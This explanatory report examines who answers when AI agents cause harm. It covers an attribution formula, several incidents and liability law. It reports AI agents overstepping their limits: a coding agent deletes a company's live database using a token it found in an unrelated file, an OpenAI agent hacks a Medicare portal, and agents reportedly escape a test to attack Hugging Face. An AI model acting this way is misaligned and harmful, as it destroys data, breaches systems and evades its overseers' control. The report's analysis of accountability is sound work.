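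The calculation doesn't give exact shares. If both parties could have foreseen the cold night, the formula fixes the ratio of the managers' share to the supplier's at 8 to 7, but not how much to leave for institutions. The formula allows 53% for the managers and 47% for the supplier, but it also allows 40% for the managers, 35% for the supplier and 25% for a regulator.

The definition of contribution also fails when either of two decisions would have been enough to cause the outcome. If one approval is enough to close a complaint and two overseers both approve, removing either approval changes nothing, so each overseer has a contribution of zero, even though each could have been careless.

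Hu and colleagues tested only part of the idea. Their software used an agent's steps so far to predict whether it would fail its task. It did better than chance and an off-the-shelf language model on four sets of test tasks. In web browsing, for example, a poorly targeted search signalled a 51% risk of failure, compared with about 4% for a search suited to the task.

This could be a useful early warning, but predicting a failure does not establish who caused it. Hu and colleagues, not the software, attributed the bad search to the developer of one of the agent's add-on skills, reasoning that the developer should have set clearer limits. They acknowledge that nobody can observe causal contribution directly, and that people must decide what was foreseeable and how much weight each kind of duty deserves.

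Hu and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that keeping such records would be expensive, which would favour large companies and slow useful products. They reply that lack of trust holds agents back more than lack of records does. That may be true of the industry, but a small landlord would still have to pay for the records. The second is that parties with different values will never agree on the weights. They reply that writing the weights down at least makes the disagreement visible, which is a good reason to do it even if nobody ever runs the calculation.

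Their claim that explicit provenance is the "only viable basis" for responsibility is too strong, since courts divided blame between companies long before agents existed. For a deployer, the most valuable part of provenance is the record of what each party knew and had agreed to do before the harm, because people's memories tend to change afterwards.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. The next day, PocketOS's founder described what happened (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

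The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when its login details failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token (a digital key) that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The volume held live data, and the backups seemed to have been deleted with it.

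On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The missing data was back by Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that his team restored it within 30 minutes after he connected with Crane.

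Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that PocketOS had no warning of how much this one could do. Railway replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that its set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Both can be partly right, because Abdelwahab says the narrower tokens can be restricted to a single environment but does not say that they limit what a token can do there. A token for the live environment might still have allowed the deletion.

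The table puts the four questions to each company.

| | Part in the cause | Could have prevented it by | Explanation and repair | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the customer | Left a powerful token where the agent could find it | Keeping tokens out of the agent's reach and a recent backup elsewhere | Published an account and helped rental firms rebuild bookings | Bore the cost of its own emergency work; may owe its customers under their contracts |
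| Cursor, the agent's maker | Supplied the software through which the agent sent the command | Blocking destructive commands or requiring approval | Should explain why its safeguards did not stop the command | No public ruling or settlement |
| Anthropic, the model's maker | Supplied the model that produced the command | Training the model to ask before deleting anything | Should explain the model's behaviour | No public ruling or settlement |
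| Railway, the infrastructure provider | Carried out the deletion at once | Delaying deletions and making token permissions clear | Restored the data and changed its system | Did the recovery work; no public ruling or settlement |

Railway had perhaps the easiest fix. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older route that the agent used did not. Railway added the delay there within days. PocketOS could also have cut its loss from three months of data to one day by keeping a daily backup with another company, which required no knowledge of agents.

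Cursor's share of responsibility is harder to judge because Crane does not mention whether PocketOS had allowed the agent to run commands without approval. Crane does quote Cursor's advertised protections against destructive commands and says they failed. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and reported no reply. Anthropic was probably the least able to prevent this deletion because it could not know what the token did, though looking for a key in unrelated files is a fault in the model.

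Logs would not have settled any of this. Railway's system received a valid token and treated the request like any other from PocketOS's account. The agent also wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken. Agents' explanations of their own actions are unreliable, so that text is weak evidence about the cause, and it provides none about how the four companies should share the blame.

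### The Medicare portal and the late warning

In the PocketOS case, four companies could blame one another. When one of OpenAI's internal agents broke into an Australian government website, OpenAI had nobody else to blame, because it had built the model, run the agent and set the task.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, without the safeguards its public models have. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

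OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or other personal information. Staff at Services Australia saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived.

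The warning came 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI had a record of what its agent had done, which suggests poor monitoring. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. Better logs might have shortened the first delay but would not have shortened the second.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. He said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and apologised for how it had responded. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer,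 told a parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had introduced measures to prevent a repeat.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures for malicious cyberattacks were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. The review recommends that Australia consider making AI companies report safety incidents within a fixed time. The department's findings don't establish legal liability. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

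A deployer can fix the smaller version of this problem now. The housing company and its supplier should each name a person who receives urgent reports, with a phone number and a deputy. If a report goes to an inbox that someone checks once a day, it could sit unread for most of a 24-hour deadline.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Some of the facts are undisputed, because OpenAI itself announced that its AI had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials and an unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

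In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. The complaint also alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The state makes these claims "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has not yet proved them.

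OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. His first point may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but if every major lab knew that agents might misbehave in this way, it is harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have expected the attack.

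The case centres on foreseeability. The Attorney General of California rejects the description of the AI as "rogue" and calls the attack entirely foreseeable, given how OpenAI chose to run its tests. On that argument, the company is responsible because of decisions it made before the agents started, however surprising their later actions were.

The state wants a judge to order changes, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices the state challenges. It is not asking for compensation for Hugging Face, the company the agents attacked, so even a complete victory would not settle who pays for the damage.

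### Liability law in December 2026

No country has a complete law on liability for agents, so most claims depend on ordinary rules about negligence, contracts and products. Three recent developments show how those rules are changing.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for incorrect information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, found the airline negligent and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information rather than taking actions. Still, a company that is liable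 for what its software tells a customer could hardly expect to avoid liability when the software cancels the customer's booking.

California wrote a similar principle into law with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. If a rental firm sued PocketOS and Cursor in California, neither could use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but each could blame the other, or Railway, and the court would decide how to divide the blame.

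The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* notes that the directive makes clear that software, including AI, can be a product. An injured person will be able to claim from the manufacturer of a defective agent without proving carelessness. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, though courts may presume either in some circumstances, for example when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

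If the housing company were in the EU, the tenant who went to hospital might have a claim against the agent's supplier under the directive. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, and only individuals can claim. The rental firms could not claim for lost business records, and Moffatt could not claim for an expensive ticket, nor the stranger on the gym waiting list for a lost place.

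The EU also planned an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by carelessness with AI. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and has since done so. Some papers still cite it as if it were current, including Hu and colleagues' paper, which argues that its presumptions would not work when harm comes from several components interacting. Without the directive, a tenant in the EU who wanted to sue her landlord for carelessly supervising an AI agent would have to rely on her own country's law.

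### When an approval should count against the overseer

None of these laws gives an employer general protection from liability because its overseer approved an action. The housing company owes its tenants working heating whether or not someone pressed "approve". The approval matters more when the company decides whether its own employee did anything wrong.

In the hypothetical case of the £6,200 payment to a thief, who answers for the payment depends heavily on the circumstances. In every version below, the agent proposes the payment, an overseer approves it, and the company still owes the plumber the money.

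| What the overseer faced | Should the approval count against her? | Who else should answer |
|---|---|---|
| The request left out the change of bank account | No, because she could not have known | Whoever designed the request and let the agent edit bank details |
| The request showed the change, but it was her 300th that day | Very little | The manager who set the workload |
| She questioned the change and her manager told her to approve | Very little, unless she knew it was fraud | The manager |
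| The request showed the change, she had time and training, and she skipped the required phone call | Yes | The company, for checking whether others skip the call too |

The last row is necessary because if overseers could never be at fault, their approval would mean little and tenants would lose a protection that sometimes works. Sterz and colleagues' conditions explain the difference between the rows. The overseer in the last row could stop the payment, knew what she needed to know and was able to act on it, while in every other row she lacked at least one of these.

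The same reasoning applies between companies. A supplier's contract may make the customer responsible for reviewing everything the agent does. That is reasonable if the product shows the customer the information needed for the review. If the product hides a change of bank details, the clause shifts the blame to a company that had no chance to prevent the loss.

Managers who know how a case ended tend to think the warning signs were obvious. To correct for this, safety investigators sometimes use a substitution test, which asks whether a competent colleague in the same position would have acted differently. The housing company could put the same request, with the names changed, into the ordinary work of several other overseers at a similar point in their shifts. If most of them also approve it, the company should fix the request or the workload before it disciplines anyone.
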